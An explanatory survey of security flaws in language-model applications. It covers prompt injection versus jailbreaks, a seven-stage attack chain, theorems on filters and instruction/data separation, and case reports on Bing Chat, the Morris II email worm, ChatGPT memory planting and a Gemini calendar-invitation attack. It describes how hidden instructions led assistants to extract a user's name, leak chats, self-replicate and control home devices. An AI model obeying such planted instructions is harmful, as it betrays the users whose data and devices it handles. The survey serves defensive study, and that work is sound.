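# Security vulnerabilities in large language models: from prompt injection to multi-step attacks

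## How language-model applications work and where they can be attacked

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a continuation of it. Chatbots, email assistants and coding tools are ordinary software built around such a model. The software collects text from various sources, passes it to the model, and uses the output. In 2022 people began to notice that anyone who could get a few sentences into the model's input could often redirect the whole application. The early attacks were mostly pranks. Later ones, most of them staged by researchers, extracted private files from a company or ran an attacker's code on a programmer's machine. The easiest way to see how pranks led to these attacks is to follow a single harmless request through an application.

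### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone types "summarise my unread email" into an assistant that has access to their mailbox. The model also receives the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions for how the assistant should behave and lists the tools it may use, such as tools for searching the mailbox, sending mail and deleting it. The application puts the user's request after the system prompt and passes both to the model as one sequence of tokens (short fragments of text, each with its own number).

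The model can only produce text, so it cannot search the mailbox directly. Its first output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the search tool and specifies unread messages. The application recognises the format, runs the search itself, and adds the results, say eleven emails with senders, subjects and bodies, to the end of the text so far. It then runs the model again on the system prompt, the request, the tool call and the emails. This time the model outputs a summary, which the application displays.

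OpenAI documents the exact message layout for its gpt-oss models. Special marker tokens open and close each message, and a header gives the message's role, which is system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The "developer" message holds what most people call the system prompt, while the "system" message holds things like the date. In the documentation's example, a user asks about the weather. After the weather tool returns a result, the application sends the entire transcript back to the model, including the model's earlier reasoning. When instructions from different roles conflict, the documentation gives system messages the highest priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages.

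The context window is the single sequence of tokens that the model reads before it answers. Our eleven emails sit in it with a label that marks them as outside content, which the model may use but should never obey (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). The label, though, is just more tokens in the same sequence, and inside the model only training enforces this rule. Ye and colleagues argue that training enforces it poorly because models identify who is speaking largely by how the text sounds.

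The email summary took two passes through the model. A longer job ("answer anything urgent and file the rest") repeats the cycle of tool call, result and new output many times, and people usually call a system that does this an agent. Simon Willison, a software developer whose weblog has followed these attacks since 2022, collected 211 definitions of "agent" from Twitter users. He then settled on something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). The loop matters for security because each pass can bring in new text, some of it written by strangers, and the model produces its next action with that text in its input.

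Text also enters the context window by routes the user doesn't watch. With retrieval, the application searches for documents, messages or web pages that seem relevant to a request and adds them to the context window, even if the user has never opened them. Memory consists of notes that an assistant stores in one session and loads in later ones. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, lets a user attach a mailbox from one supplier and a code repository from another, a combination that neither supplier may have planned for.

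### Prompt injection

A twelfth unread email might come from a stranger who addresses the assistant instead of the mailbox's owner and tells it to forward some of the other messages. If the assistant does so, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions placed in its input by someone with no authority to give them. The stranger only needs to get text into the context window and doesn't have to change the model's trained parameters.

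On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was told to translate a text into French but followed an instruction in the text instead, even after he added a warning that the text might try to trick it. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program builds a database command by combining its own code with whatever a visitor typed, so that a visitor can slip in a command. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of the time.

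Willison popularized the term "prompt injection", but Willison (2025) credits it to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who wrote of "a prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022. The company Preamble dates its own private report of the flaw to 3 May 2022 in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).

Those first cases were direct injections, because the attacker typed to the model himself. A user of a translation service is entitled to ask for a translation, but not to cancel the developer's instructions. The twelfth email is an indirect injection: the attacker plants text in content that the model later reads for someone else. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, date this variant to 2023 and point out that the user is now the victim rather than the attacker. One doctored web page can reach every user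 whose assistant fetches it, with no extra work for the attacker. Attackers have also hidden instructions in images, in audio, and in text of the same colour as the page.

Many people use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something that its makers trained it to refuse, or that its operator told it to refuse. Someone who coaxes a bare chatbot into giving a recipe for napalm has jailbroken it, with no third party involved. The twelfth email may need no jailbreak, because forwarding mail is part of the assistant's job. Willison's (2024) test for prompt injection, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether an application has joined trusted and untrusted text; if it hasn't, there is no prompt injection. He worries that developers who think "prompt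 injection" refers to rude or embarrassing chatbots will conclude that it's the model maker's problem and leave their own applications vulnerable.

Not everyone follows him. The vendor Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard references, the OWASP list of top risks for language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. According to the OECD's summary of its taxonomy, the US standards institute NIST lists direct and indirect injection, with a separate heading for misuse. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if the user's text impersonates a more privileged role. Two figures for "prompt injection" can therefore easily measure different things.

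### The lethal trifecta

Whether the twelfth email does any damage depends on what the assistant can access. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

An email assistant has all three elements. The mailbox is private data, and it is also untrusted content because anyone who knows the address can add to it. The tool that sends mail can carry data out. In Willison's illustration, the attacker emails the assistant and claims that its owner wants his password-reset emails forwarded to the attacker's address and then deleted. In our earlier walk-through, the application would paste this message into the context window along with the other eleven. The model might then output a search for reset emails, followed by calls to the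 sending and deleting tools. The application would run each of them because they look exactly like calls the owner might have wanted, and the owner may well still get the summary he asked for.

These systems do not behave the same way every time, so the attack could fail on one run and work on the next. An attacker whose first email fails can send another.

Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft. Removing the sending tool alone may not stop data from getting out, because an application that loads an image from a web address, or shows a link for the user to click, can leak data inside the address. Willison lists fourteen products, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which people found this kind of vulnerability between April 2023 and February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. This stops the leak, but the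 model remains just as likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

It also does little for users who assemble their own set of tools through MCP, where no vendor oversees the combination. Sometimes a single connector is enough for an attack. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues (which anyone can file), read private repositories, and publish changes where an outsider could see them.

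The trifecta is a rule about data theft, not a general test of safety. An injected instruction to delete the owner's mail can succeed even if the application has no way to send data out. The same is true of an instruction to turn on the heating or open a window, which Brodt and colleagues list among the physical effects possible through an assistant that controls a smart home.

### The seven stages

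Security analysts often describe an intrusion as a kill chain, a list of the stages that an attack may pass through. Brodt and colleagues drew one up for attacks on language-model applications, which they call "promptware" because the prompt does the work of malicious code. It has seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the context window, by direct or indirect injection.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model past a refusal that would otherwise stop the attack.
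3. Reconnaissance: the injected instructions get the model to go through its context and tools and work out what data and actions are within reach.
4. Persistence: the attacker's text lodges in a memory, a mailbox or a document store from which it can return to the context window later.
5. Command and control: the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the internet, so that the attacker can change its task after the injection.
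6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications, users or devices.
7. Action on objective: the attacker gets what he was after, such as data, money or control of a machine.

Brodt and colleagues offer the list as an aid to thinking and do not insist on the order, since attackers skip and merge stages. Only command and control depends on persistence. The model carries out reconnaissance after the break-in, whereas in a conventional intrusion the attacker scouts the target before breaking in.

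In an essay for the policy site Lawfare, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) apply the stages to a real demonstration of an attack that began with instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant ended up launching Zoom and streaming video of the user. By their account, the attack involved five of the seven stages, all but reconnaissance and command and control.

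Some of those stages require no extra work from the attacker. The invitation counts as persistent because it stays in the calendar, where a later request can retrieve it. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence, and distinguish it from planting text in the assistant's memory, which loads into every later conversation whatever the topic. By the same rule, our twelfth email gains a persistence stage just by staying in the mailbox, so whether the stranger's attack has two stages or three depends on the coding rule.

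### What "more complex" can mean

Brodt and colleagues report that published attacks have passed through more stages since 2023. Attacks can become more complex in at least three ways. They can have more stages, cross more products or trust boundaries, or require more skill, time or money from the attacker. A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that different people control or that deserve different degrees of trust. One kind of complexity can increase while another stays the same or falls, so the added stages don't by themselves show that attacks have become more complex in the other ways.

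Reconnaissance adds a stage to an attack but saves the attacker work, because the model identifies which application has picked up the attacker's text, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance. Brodt and colleagues count four stages in ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce assistant, but part of it relied on an expired web domain that Salesforce's software still trusted and that was for sale for $5.

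Brodt and colleagues classify lateral movement by the boundary the attack crosses: between agents in one application, between applications on one device, or between different people's devices. An attack can cross many such boundaries within this one stage. For example, a single email from the attacker can spread from person to person if it gets each recipient's assistant to copy the instructions into outgoing mail.

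The effort an attack requires can also rise while everything else about it stays the same. Each jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models and filters, so a plain attack on a single chatbot may now take far more effort than in 2023, even with the same few stages. A rising number of stages could therefore mean that attackers have become more skilled, but it could equally mean that products now have mailboxes, memories and tools, which give an injected instruction more parts of the system to reach.

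### Flaws, demonstrations and victims

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. In a demonstration, someone carries out an attack to show that it works, usually a researcher using test accounts. In an attack on real victims, the targets never agreed to take part and stand to lose something. Writers often blur these distinctions, and "incident" can mean any of the three. The thirty-six cases that Brodt and colleagues analyse include both studies and real-world events, but most are demonstrations by researchers.

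People have attacked live products from the beginning. On 15 September 2022, three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Strangers soon got it to recite its hidden instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The attack hit a real company, but the harm was mainly embarrassment.

The first real-world financial impact came later. Brodt and colleagues date it to November 2024, when someone posing as an administrator persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The case is an awkward example of theft because Freysa was a public game in which players paid for the chance to win the money that way.

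## What theory says about separating instructions from data

Since 2023, several groups have tried to prove that prompt injection can't be fixed as cleanly as SQL injection. Most of their proofs rule out only one kind of guarantee, which is less than their titles suggest.

### The repair that databases have

Suppose a website searches a customer database using commands in a language called SQL. The website builds each command by pasting the name a visitor types between two quotation marks. The database receives the command as a single string and uses the punctuation to separate instructions from values. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the value early, and the database treats the text after it as part of the command. The visitor may then be able to read or delete the whole customer table.

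With a parameterised query, the program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name. The database parses the command and fixes its structure before it receives the name, which it then treats only as a value. If the name contains quotation marks and SQL keywords, the database searches for that exact text and finds no match. The programmer doesn't need to recognise attacks or predict how people will word them.

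In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A database processes commands and values differently, which lets engineers enforce the separation, but a model simply uses all its input to predict the next token. Developers can train it to favour their instructions or mark some of the text as data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection.

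David C would rather treat the flaw as a case of the "confused deputy", an old term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. The email assistant from the previous section is an example, because it has its owner's authority to send mail and a stranger gets it to use that authority. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", with a risk that developers can reduce but not remove.

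Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison with SQL injection, though they find the same root cause in both flaws. They point out, among other differences, that SQL injection is deterministic and prompt injection isn't. Trying an attack once on a repaired search box therefore shows whether the repair stops that attack, but an assistant that ignores a malicious email in one test may follow the same email in the next.

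*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), an early attempt to measure the problem, tested nine models and found that none reliably separated instructions from data. Neither rewording the prompts nor further training made a model reliable while keeping it useful. The results leave open whether better training could succeed.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when training makes a bad behaviour unlikely without eliminating it. They give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and treat the trained model as a mixture of two text generators:

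P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The mixture has an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊. The weight of P₋ before any prompt is α, which training makes small, and β measures how different the two parts are. Roughly, each additional sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the weight of P₋ relative to P₊ by e^β. A prompt made of such sentences therefore shifts the mixture towards P₋, and if α is above zero, a long enough prompt will shift it almost completely.

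Their main theorem gives a length that is long enough, counted in sentences:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here ε is how close the attacker wants to bring the model's average score to the ill-behaved part's level. The length of the prompt the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models. At those values, if further training made a behaviour a thousand times rarer, log 1/α would grow by about 6.9, and the attacker would need between a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences more. Sampling several answers and keeping the best-behaved one also adds only a logarithmic term to this length. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour helps more, because the length in the theorem then grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

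They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model, by fine-tuning a copy of it to behave badly and feeding the copy's sentences to the original. The original began behaving badly too after about three sentences, close to the prediction. The copy only approximates P₋, because nobody can extract the true P₋ from a model. The theorem also requires that the two parts stay distinguishable as the prompt grows, that P₋ stay bad whatever the prompt, and that α remain above zero after training.

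The theorem fits jailbreaks better than injections. Its framework gives a sentence the same score no matter who asked for it, but a tool call that forwards the owner's mail is fine if the owner requested it and theft if a stranger did. The framework also scores only text, not the effects of that text. If an assistant has no tool for sending mail, the attacks the theorem describes could make it write a terrible summary but could not make it forward a message.

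### Filters around the model

If training can't remove the behaviour, a developer might put a filter in front of the model to catch malicious text. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no fast filter can do this.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that opening it takes a fixed amount of computing. In this version, the solver has to square a number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut and can work out the answer quickly.

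The attacker locks a harmful instruction with a puzzle that takes time to solve, then hides both in an innocent-looking prompt written by a language model. This model normally uses random numbers to help pick each word, but the attacker replaces them with the puzzle and the locked instruction, which also look random. The target model recovers these numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, and carries out the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the target model does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

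The result depends on the existence of such puzzles, which cryptographers widely accept, and on the gap in speed between the filter and the model. Ball and colleagues defend the gap by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to make the filter itself safe. Two further theorems cover much slower filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a shared secret or a public key.

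The bigger limitation is the target model, which Ball and colleagues built to decode hidden instructions and themselves call contrived. They show that such models exist, but not that any real email assistant works this way. They defend the example by comparing it to a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that also looked contrived until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but developers can't use it to estimate how often a particular filter will fail.

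They prove a similar result for filters on the model's output, even filters that run longer than the model. But they add that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. This matters a great deal for a system with limited permissions. It is hard to judge whether a business plan will do damage in five years, but a filter can easily check whether a tool call would send mail to an address outside the company, and the theorem doesn't rule out that check.

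Another kind of filter rewrites suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such filter can simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. If a prompt is changed in tiny steps from safe to unsafe, the filter leaves it alone as long as it is safe. Because the filter treats similar prompts alike, it can't suddenly start making changes at the threshold of danger, so a prompt exactly on that threshold also passes through unchanged.

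A prompt exactly on the threshold isn't much of a threat, and a developer could set the threshold a little lower than necessary. Bhatt and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, in which a whole region of prompts stays unsafe despite the wrapper, but it requires the danger to rise faster than the wrapper can reduce it. The basic argument also treats prompts as points in a space without gaps, while real text comes in separate tokens. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues show only that a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must rewrite two different prompts in the same way.

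They checked the proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical deductions. The check rules out errors in the reasoning, but it can't show that real prompts meet the assumptions. They say the theorems don't cover training, changes to the model, hard blocklists, output filters, human review, or systems that reject inputs. The result therefore doesn't apply to blocking the stranger's email or refusing the tool call afterwards. David C does warn against blocklists, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase a forbidden sentence.

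### Building the boundary into the model

The remaining possibility is to change the model itself. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In a standard model, the word "send" gets the same embedding in the developer's system prompt as in a stranger's email. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) base an impossibility proof on this in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They compared public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the model family.

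The proof starts with the problem of guessing, from the model's internal representation, whether a piece of text is trusted or untrusted. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two kinds produce identical representations and 1 when their representations never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, for example, the best guess is wrong 5% of the time.

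Next, untrusted text has to influence the model's output, since otherwise the model couldn't summarise an email. Finally, anyone can encode the same meaning in an unlimited number of ways, and training covers only some of them. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working entirely inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions about refusing requests and using tools depend only on what the untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded.

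The proof rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that attacks succeed. Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on two small models, and both models refused every time. They also assume that the overlap persists in the model's deeper layers, where context has already changed the representations. Their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B support this assumption but do not prove it.

The property also fits the mailbox example poorly, because a model that forwarded mail whenever an email included that instruction, however it was worded, would satisfy the property perfectly. The theorem excludes systems in which separate software decides whether a tool may run, so it doesn't limit what permissions can achieve.

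It also excludes models in which each token carries an origin tag that an attacker can't forge. Pant and colleagues cite *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) as an early example. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so "send" in an email starts out as a different list of numbers from "send" in an instruction. The application has to mark in advance which text is data, which is easy for an email client and harder for a general chatbot.

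Zverev and colleagues placed stray instructions in either the instruction part or the data part of an input, and scored models on following the former and ignoring the latter. ASIDE raised the scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary versions of the same models. On four sets of indirect injections, all limited to a single exchange, the average share of successful attacks fell as follows:

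| Test set | Ordinary model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

These models weren't trained against attacks, so the improvement comes from the design. But more than a quarter of the attacks on the StruQ sets still worked. The tag reliably identifies where each token came from, but the model can still follow instructions in the data. A design may therefore offer no security guarantee even if an impossibility proof doesn't apply to it.

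Later designs do better on fixed tests. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) builds the origin of each token into attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of a model's input. Attack success stayed below 1% on four test sets for three models. Switching off the origin signal in the trained Llama model raised attack success to between 68% and 90%, which is good evidence that the signal had kept it low.

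*Semantic Overlays* (2026), which also marks data inside the model, tested its design against an attacker with full access to the model's parameters. An automated search for effective wording succeeded on 36 of 50 test items. After further training against attacks, the same search succeeded on 7 of 50, and on a strict reading the model obeyed the attacker in only one or two of those. The improvement may not hold against other attacks.

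Researchers also disagree about whether instructions and data are the right things to separate. An agent on a long job often has to follow instructions it finds along the way, such as those in a configuration file. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that what matters is whether an instruction is appropriate in context. Its supporting experiment used 8,400 emails in pairs that differed in one clause, which asserted authority in one version and was neutral in the other.

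Two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was difficult for these detectors because they look for typical attack phrases, and the emails contained none. But even a better detector would face the same difficulty if it saw only the email, because the right response depends on what the user has authorised.

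### How much a small success rate matters

If developers can make injections rare but not impossible, it matters how rare. The figures in the next two calculations are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose an injected email succeeds 0.5% of the time and attempts are independent. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 attempts, that chance rises to about 99%, and sending 1,000 emails costs very little.

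Multi-step attacks favour the defender because every stage has to succeed. If an attack needs five stages and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. Cutting one stage's success rate to 10% lowers this to 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or 4%, so the defender doesn't have to make any stage impossible. However, an attacker who could run the weakened chain 100 times, with each attempt independent, would succeed at least once with probability 98%.

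In practice attempts aren't independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that a certain email always works on one assistant in 200 and never on the other 199. Sending that email 100 times to the same assistant would then be no more likely to succeed than sending it once. Wolf and colleagues show that within a single conversation, a model's refusals make later attempts harder because they become part of the text it continues. An attacker can avoid this by sending a new email to a new session.

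Attackers also learn from failure, so their later attempts may be better. But learning this way takes time and leaves traces. David C expects that most attackers will need to refine their attacks, and recommends watching for failed tool calls, which could expose an attack before it works.

Multiplying the success rates along a chain is correct if each 80% was measured in runs where all the earlier stages had succeeded. If each stage was tested separately, the true rate for the chain could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It would be 80% if the same runs succeeded at every stage, which is plausible when one model processes the same malicious text throughout. Weakening a stage also doesn't help if the attacker can skip it. An attack that steals data in one session doesn't need persistence, so protecting the assistant's memory won't stop it.

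### Making the flaw harmless

Developers can still limit what a fooled model can do, despite these theorems. David C recommends restricting the system's actions with ordinary deterministic software. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger isn't allowed to send mail from the owner's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be either. The stranger's instructions to send mail may still influence the model, but it won't have the tool to carry them out.

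For some designs, this can be proved to work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) considers agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, and compares what they can leak with what a reference agent would leak. It gives machine-checked verdicts on 25 example agents, some secure and some not. One lesson is that a lock on the agent's actions has to be in place before the first untrusted text arrives. The method doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare against.

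A fixed plan can also fail later. Brodt and colleagues describe attacks in which the injected text leaves behind a conditional instruction that has no effect until the user says something ordinary in a later turn.

The restrictions also have drawbacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey with its own tests, found that defences of this type can enforce strict limits but often cost up to three times as much to run, or refuse so early that the agent is useless for complex tasks. An assistant that can't send mail while it reads mail won't answer urgent messages for its owner. It can still give its owner a false summary, because a stranger can influence what the model writes without access to any tool. David C advises that systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

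## Case reports: assistants that leak, remember and spread instructions

The theorems do not establish what an injected instruction can achieve in a real product. Since early 2023, researchers have tested this by attacking live assistants, or imitations of them, and publishing the results.

### Bing Chat, 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection as a class of attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching the web, handling email, looking up contacts and storing notes. The tools all returned prepared content. According to Vice, they got access to Bing Chat, Microsoft's new search assistant, after their preprint came out and tried the techniques there too. Willison (2023), in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, linked to the demonstration on 1 March.

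Users of Microsoft's Edge browser could switch on a sidebar that let Bing Chat read the page in the open tab, including text that the page didn't display. Greshake and colleagues hid instructions there telling Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but they didn't specify how. In one session, the user asked about tomorrow's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about his plans and his work. When he said he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his real name. Later it offered him a link with the name encoded in the address, so that clicking it would send the name to the attacker.

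The attack crossed one boundary, from a stranger's web page into a private conversation, and the victim had to give his name and then click for it to work. The filters were easy to bypass. Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but not if the same kind of text arrived in a web page. Microsoft at one point stopped Bing Chat from reading pages hosted on GitHub Pages, but this did not block malicious pages hosted elsewhere.

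Attackers soon no longer needed the user to click. *Bing Chat*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how text in a user comment or an advertisement could trigger a data leak through the URL of an image that the browser loads automatically.

Greshake and colleagues went further on their mock applications. One, an email client, read a malicious message, looked up the user's contacts and sent the message on to them. Another fetched new instructions from a simulated attacker's server before answering each request. A third stored part of the injection in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, when it began following the attacker's instructions again. In these last two tests, the instructions only made the model talk like a pirate. Some of the tests also started from a model that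 was already compromised, so they did not test the harder step of compromising it. Still, by early 2023 there were working prototypes of self-spreading email, remote control and persistence, for products that mostly didn't exist yet.

### Morris II: email that copies itself

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published Morris II in March 2024. It targets email assistants that retrieve stored mail when they draft a reply. The attacker's email contains a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the whole text into the output, and a further task such as collecting personal details. When the assistant retrieves this email, the model writes a reply that contains the copied instructions and the personal details. The reply then enters someone else's mailbox, where another assistant stores it.

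*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the tests, which used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. "Zero-click" here means that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The attack still requires the assistant to store, retrieve and process the message without anyone stepping in.

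At a success rate of one in five, the worm needs about five generated messages for each new victim, assuming that every recipient has a vulnerable assistant. If only one recipient in ten has one, for example, it needs about fifty. How far the worm would spread depends on how many people use vulnerable assistants, which a laboratory test can't measure. No vendor had to fix anything, because the experiment ran in a controlled setup and not on a public email service.

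Brodt and colleagues call Morris II the first five-stage attack and find no persistence, remote control or lateral movement in any 2023 case. They reach these conclusions by counting only what the 2023 work did to Bing Chat and ChatGPT's plugins, and not what it did to mock applications, while counting everything Morris II did on a test system. If they had counted the mock applications too, self-spreading email would date from 2023. Morris II added retrieval, realistic mail and a measured rate of spread.

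Researchers have since built worms for newer agents, again in controlled settings, as in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026). The term "AI worm" now also covers a program that carries its own language model and uses it to work out how to break into each new machine, as described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). This kind of worm needs no prompt injection because the model belongs to the attacker.

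### Planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI introduced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users at the start of September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). That month, Rehberger published an attack on the memory feature that he called SpAIware.

The attack began when ChatGPT read a malicious web page for the user. The page got the model to save instructions in its memory. From then on, without another visit to the page, the ChatGPT app for macOS sent the attacker everything the user typed and every answer, including in later conversations. The app sent the data through invisible images, much as in the Bing Chat leak of 2023.

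According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI had already added a defence against such images in late 2023, a check that told the app whether an address was safe to display. But the app had to make the check, and Candid.Technology reports that this left the iOS app, and later the macOS and Android apps, exposed. The leak had previously lasted for one conversation, and memory made it permanent.

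According to TechSpot, OpenAI classified Rehberger's first report as a "safety" matter, not a security flaw, and closed the ticket. He then submitted a working demonstration of the data theft, and OpenAI updated the macOS app, which TechSpot calls a partial fix.

ZombAI followed in October 2024 and again started with a web page and a planted memory. The memory contained an instruction for ChatGPT to keep checking a discussion thread on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for new commands. By editing the thread, the attacker could give every compromised assistant a new task, which SpAIware's fixed instructions didn't allow. Brodt and colleagues count it as the first remote control of this kind on a live product. The mock application of 2023 had run the same cycle, with a pretend server in place of GitHub. If that thread were blocked, the attacker could switch to another page, so a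 lasting fix has to stop either the planting of memories or the fetching of commands.

An attacker can plant instructions in an assistant's memory without a prompt injection. *ChatGPT Tainted Memories* (Paz, 2025) describes an attack that the security firm LayerX reported to OpenAI in October 2025. A victim who is logged in to ChatGPT clicks a link to a malicious page, which makes the browser send ChatGPT a request under the victim's login. This is cross-site request forgery, a familiar flaw in ordinary websites. The request writes instructions into ChatGPT's memory, and the model loads them when the victim next asks a question. A filter that checks what the model reads on the web would not detect the instructions being added.

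### The calendar invitation

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. One of their fourteen attacks is the Zoom stream that Schneier, Brodt and colleagues broke down into stages. Others deleted appointments, located the user through the phone's browser, switched on a boiler and opened the windows of a flat.

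Google designed the assistant to prevent a calendar entry from controlling the windows. A main model plans the work and hands tasks to separate agents for the calendar, mail and home devices. Only the main model can start an agent. Each agent's context stays private, and the main model sees only the agent's output. But the calendar agent's output includes event titles, so an attacker can get text to the main model by putting it in the title of an invitation.

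The event title contains an instruction for the main model to wait until the user says something like "thanks" and then call the home agent. The user asks what's on this week, gets the list and says thank you, and the home agent opens the windows. The main model is by then handling a new message from the user, so the home agent starts as if the user had asked for it. Launching other apps, such as Zoom, worked only on Android.

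The victim does nothing unusual, so Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack. The attacker needs the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar must accept invitations from strangers unless the victim already knows the attacker. That exception matters because the attackers they have in mind include spouses, bosses and former friends.

They also scored the danger, and concluded that 73% of the threats they analysed posed a high to critical risk. The figure is easy to misread. They rated each attack's likelihood from 0 to 3 on six factors and took the average:

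| Factor | What the attack needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | A computing graduate | 2 |
| Opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User interaction | A common request | 2 |

The average is 15/6, or 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". All the attacks except phishing get this score, so the differences in risk among them come from the estimated damage. The six factors don't include how often the model obeys or how many people have windows that open over the internet, so "very likely" here means that the attack is easy to attempt.

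Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days. It added confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injections. The researchers rated the remaining risk with defences in place as very low to medium. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in a statement, although the researchers had sent it videos of the attacks working.

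### ZombieAgent and Bing Chat side by side

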